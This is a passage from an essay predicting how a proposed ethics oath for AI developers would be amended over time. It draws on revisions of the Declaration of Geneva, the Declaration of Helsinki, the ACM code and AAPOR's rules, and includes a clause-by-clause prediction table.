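The Communications of the ACM article underlined the proposed additions to the society's code. ACM (2017) later printed the second and third drafts in parallel columns, so anyone could see what the committee had changed without trusting its description. By contrast, AAPOR gave members a summary arranged by theme, which described many edits as "clarifying or editorial in nature". A summary is easier to read, but members also need the full comparison. In 1983, parallel columns would have shown that "even under threat" had moved from one of the doctors' promises to another.

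Drafters should also publish the changes they rejected and their reasons. Resneck reports that the Helsinki workgroup considered allowing wider use of placebos and decided against it after consultations in Latin America. The workgroup also considered saying that research should have "social value", but people complained that the phrase was vague and that cultures would interpret it differently. With these explanations, the next drafters can see which arguments failed and whether circumstances have changed.

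### People who swore an earlier version

The WMA's rules for revising policies don't mention doctors who took an earlier version of the pledge. A doctor who graduated in 1970 may have promised to respect life "from the time of conception", while one who graduated in 2010 promised only to respect human life. This causes few practical problems because both doctors have to follow the professional code in force where they work, but AI developers have no such code.

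The ACM solves this more neatly by having members agree to its code whenever they renew their membership, so they keep accepting the current text. A member may pay her annual fee without reading the code, but she has at least had the chance to refuse it.

A new version of an AI oath should not automatically bind people who swore an earlier one, since they never made the new promise. An engineer should stay bound by the version she swore until she swears another, and the public register should show which version that is. Oath-takers could reaffirm their promises every year, which would give them a reminder like the one that changed some Dutch bankers' advice.

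Under this rule, employers would gain less from seeking a weaker oath, because each engineer would have to give up the old promise personally and in public. The rule would also create some confusion, since after several amendments the members of one team might have sworn four different versions, and their manager would have to know what each member could refuse to do. The ratchet on technical standards would reduce confusion about the tests, but not about differences in the pledge itself.

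### Predicted changes, clause by clause

The predictions in this table are inferences, because nobody has yet amended an AI oath in use. They are based on the assumption that the oath contains clauses like the examples discussed earlier.

| Clause | Predicted change | Main evidence | Confidence | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the oath protects | Widens | Longer lists of protected people in the doctors' pledge and the ACM code | Fairly high | Two revisions add no group, or one removes a group |
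| Who has duties under it | Widens to contractors and people who supervise AI agents | Helsinki's extension from doctors to everyone in research | Moderate | Contractors ask to join and oath-takers vote to exclude them |
| Disputed uses, such as weapons | Turns vague | The doctors' compromise over abortion | Moderate | A named ban survives a revision that a large minority opposes |
| Ban on acting "against humanity" | Cites outside law | Human rights in the doctors' pledge since 2006 | Moderate | Detailed AI laws come into force and the next revision cites none |
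| Promise not to release a model early | Depends on competitors, or disappears | AI companies' loosened promises | Moderate if employers influence the text, low otherwise | The promise survives a revision after a rival has released a better model without the tests |
| Duty to report harm | Becomes stricter and more detailed | Company promises and AAPOR's disclosure rules | Moderate | A revision extends the deadline or requires the employer's permission |
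| Refusal "even under threat" | Stays, perhaps in another clause | Its removal from one promise in 1983 and return in 2005 | Low | A revision removes it entirely |

The evidence for widening is the most consistent. The doctors' list of forbidden grounds of discrimination grew longer, as did the list in the ACM's draft code, which the ACM's drafters called partial so that it could cover "new social concerns". Extending the duties to people outside the profession is more contentious. The World Medical Association (2024) now calls on everyone involved in medical research to uphold the Declaration of Helsinki, though Resneck acknowledges that some people question its authority over those who aren't doctors. This would be less of a problem for an AI oath, because contractors can swear it themselves.

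Disputes do not always make a text vaguer. After disputes over placebos in the Declaration of Helsinki, the WMA added exceptions, and its rejection of "social value" shows that drafters sometimes resist vague language. But a 150-word pledge, unlike a research code, has hardly any room for exceptions, so the prediction applies mainly to a short oath meant for everybody. If the drafters put the weapons ban in a separate pledge for volunteers, it could remain specific.

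The doctors' pledge already refers to outside standards, and an AI developers' oath is likely to do so more often as governments write laws on AI. However, the FDA stopped citing an outside text because it did not control what the text said. AI developers may also drop a reference to a law if a government weakens it, so this prediction depends on how far they trust lawmakers.

The prediction about competition is based almost entirely on examples from companies. No clause of the doctors' pledge appears to have been dropped because doctors were losing business to less scrupulous rivals. The World Medical Association (WMA) has also defended the Declaration of Helsinki against competitive pressure. When the European Union proposed measures to make its biotechnology industry more competitive, the WMA held a briefing with European doctors on keeping strong ethical safeguards in clinical trials.

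If oath-takers controlled their own text, competition might reduce the number of people willing to swear the oath rather than change its wording. Companies could discourage new staff from taking it, much as the FDA stopped requiring compliance with the Declaration of Helsinki while the WMA kept its limits on placebos. Anyone testing the prediction should therefore count oath-takers as well as amendments, since an oath that stayed strict for ten years but lost nine tenths of its supporters would hardly be a success.

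The duty to report is likely to grow, as it has in AI companies' own commitments, because reporting costs a company less than stopping work. The largest set of changes AAPOR proposed in 2026 also concerns disclosure, including a duty to say which tasks AI performed and how people checked its work. But both examples involve publishing information about one's own products or methods. A duty to tell outsiders that one's employer has harmed them is more likely to meet resistance.

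An oath that names safety tests would probably need its first amendment within three years, whereas an oath of general principles could go more than ten without one. The first estimate is based on Anthropic's eight revisions in under three years, and the second on the ACM's long gap between revisions. The first estimate would be wrong if developers still found an oath with named tests useful after five unchanged years.

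### Limits of the prediction

The sample is very small. Two of the three professional texts belong to the WMA, so they share a voting system and many delegates. The six intervals between versions of the Declaration of Geneva average 11.5 years, but one is a single year, and leaving out the Council's edits raises the mean by almost six years. This makes the average too unreliable for planning a timetable. The reasons for the older amendments are also uncertain, because the WMA rarely explained them.

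The sample also contains only texts that survived, which professional bodies kept amending because people still cared about them. Four of the six technology oaths compared earlier have no reported takers. A new AI oath is therefore more likely to be neglected than to undergo any change in the table, and each prediction applies only if enough people swear the oath to argue about its wording.

The World Medical Association has dues-paying members, a permanent staff and an annual meeting, so it was still there in 2017 to add the promise on autonomy. An AI oath has no such organisation to maintain it yet. Even with good amendment rules, nobody will be left to call a vote if the oath's organisers move to other jobs after two years.
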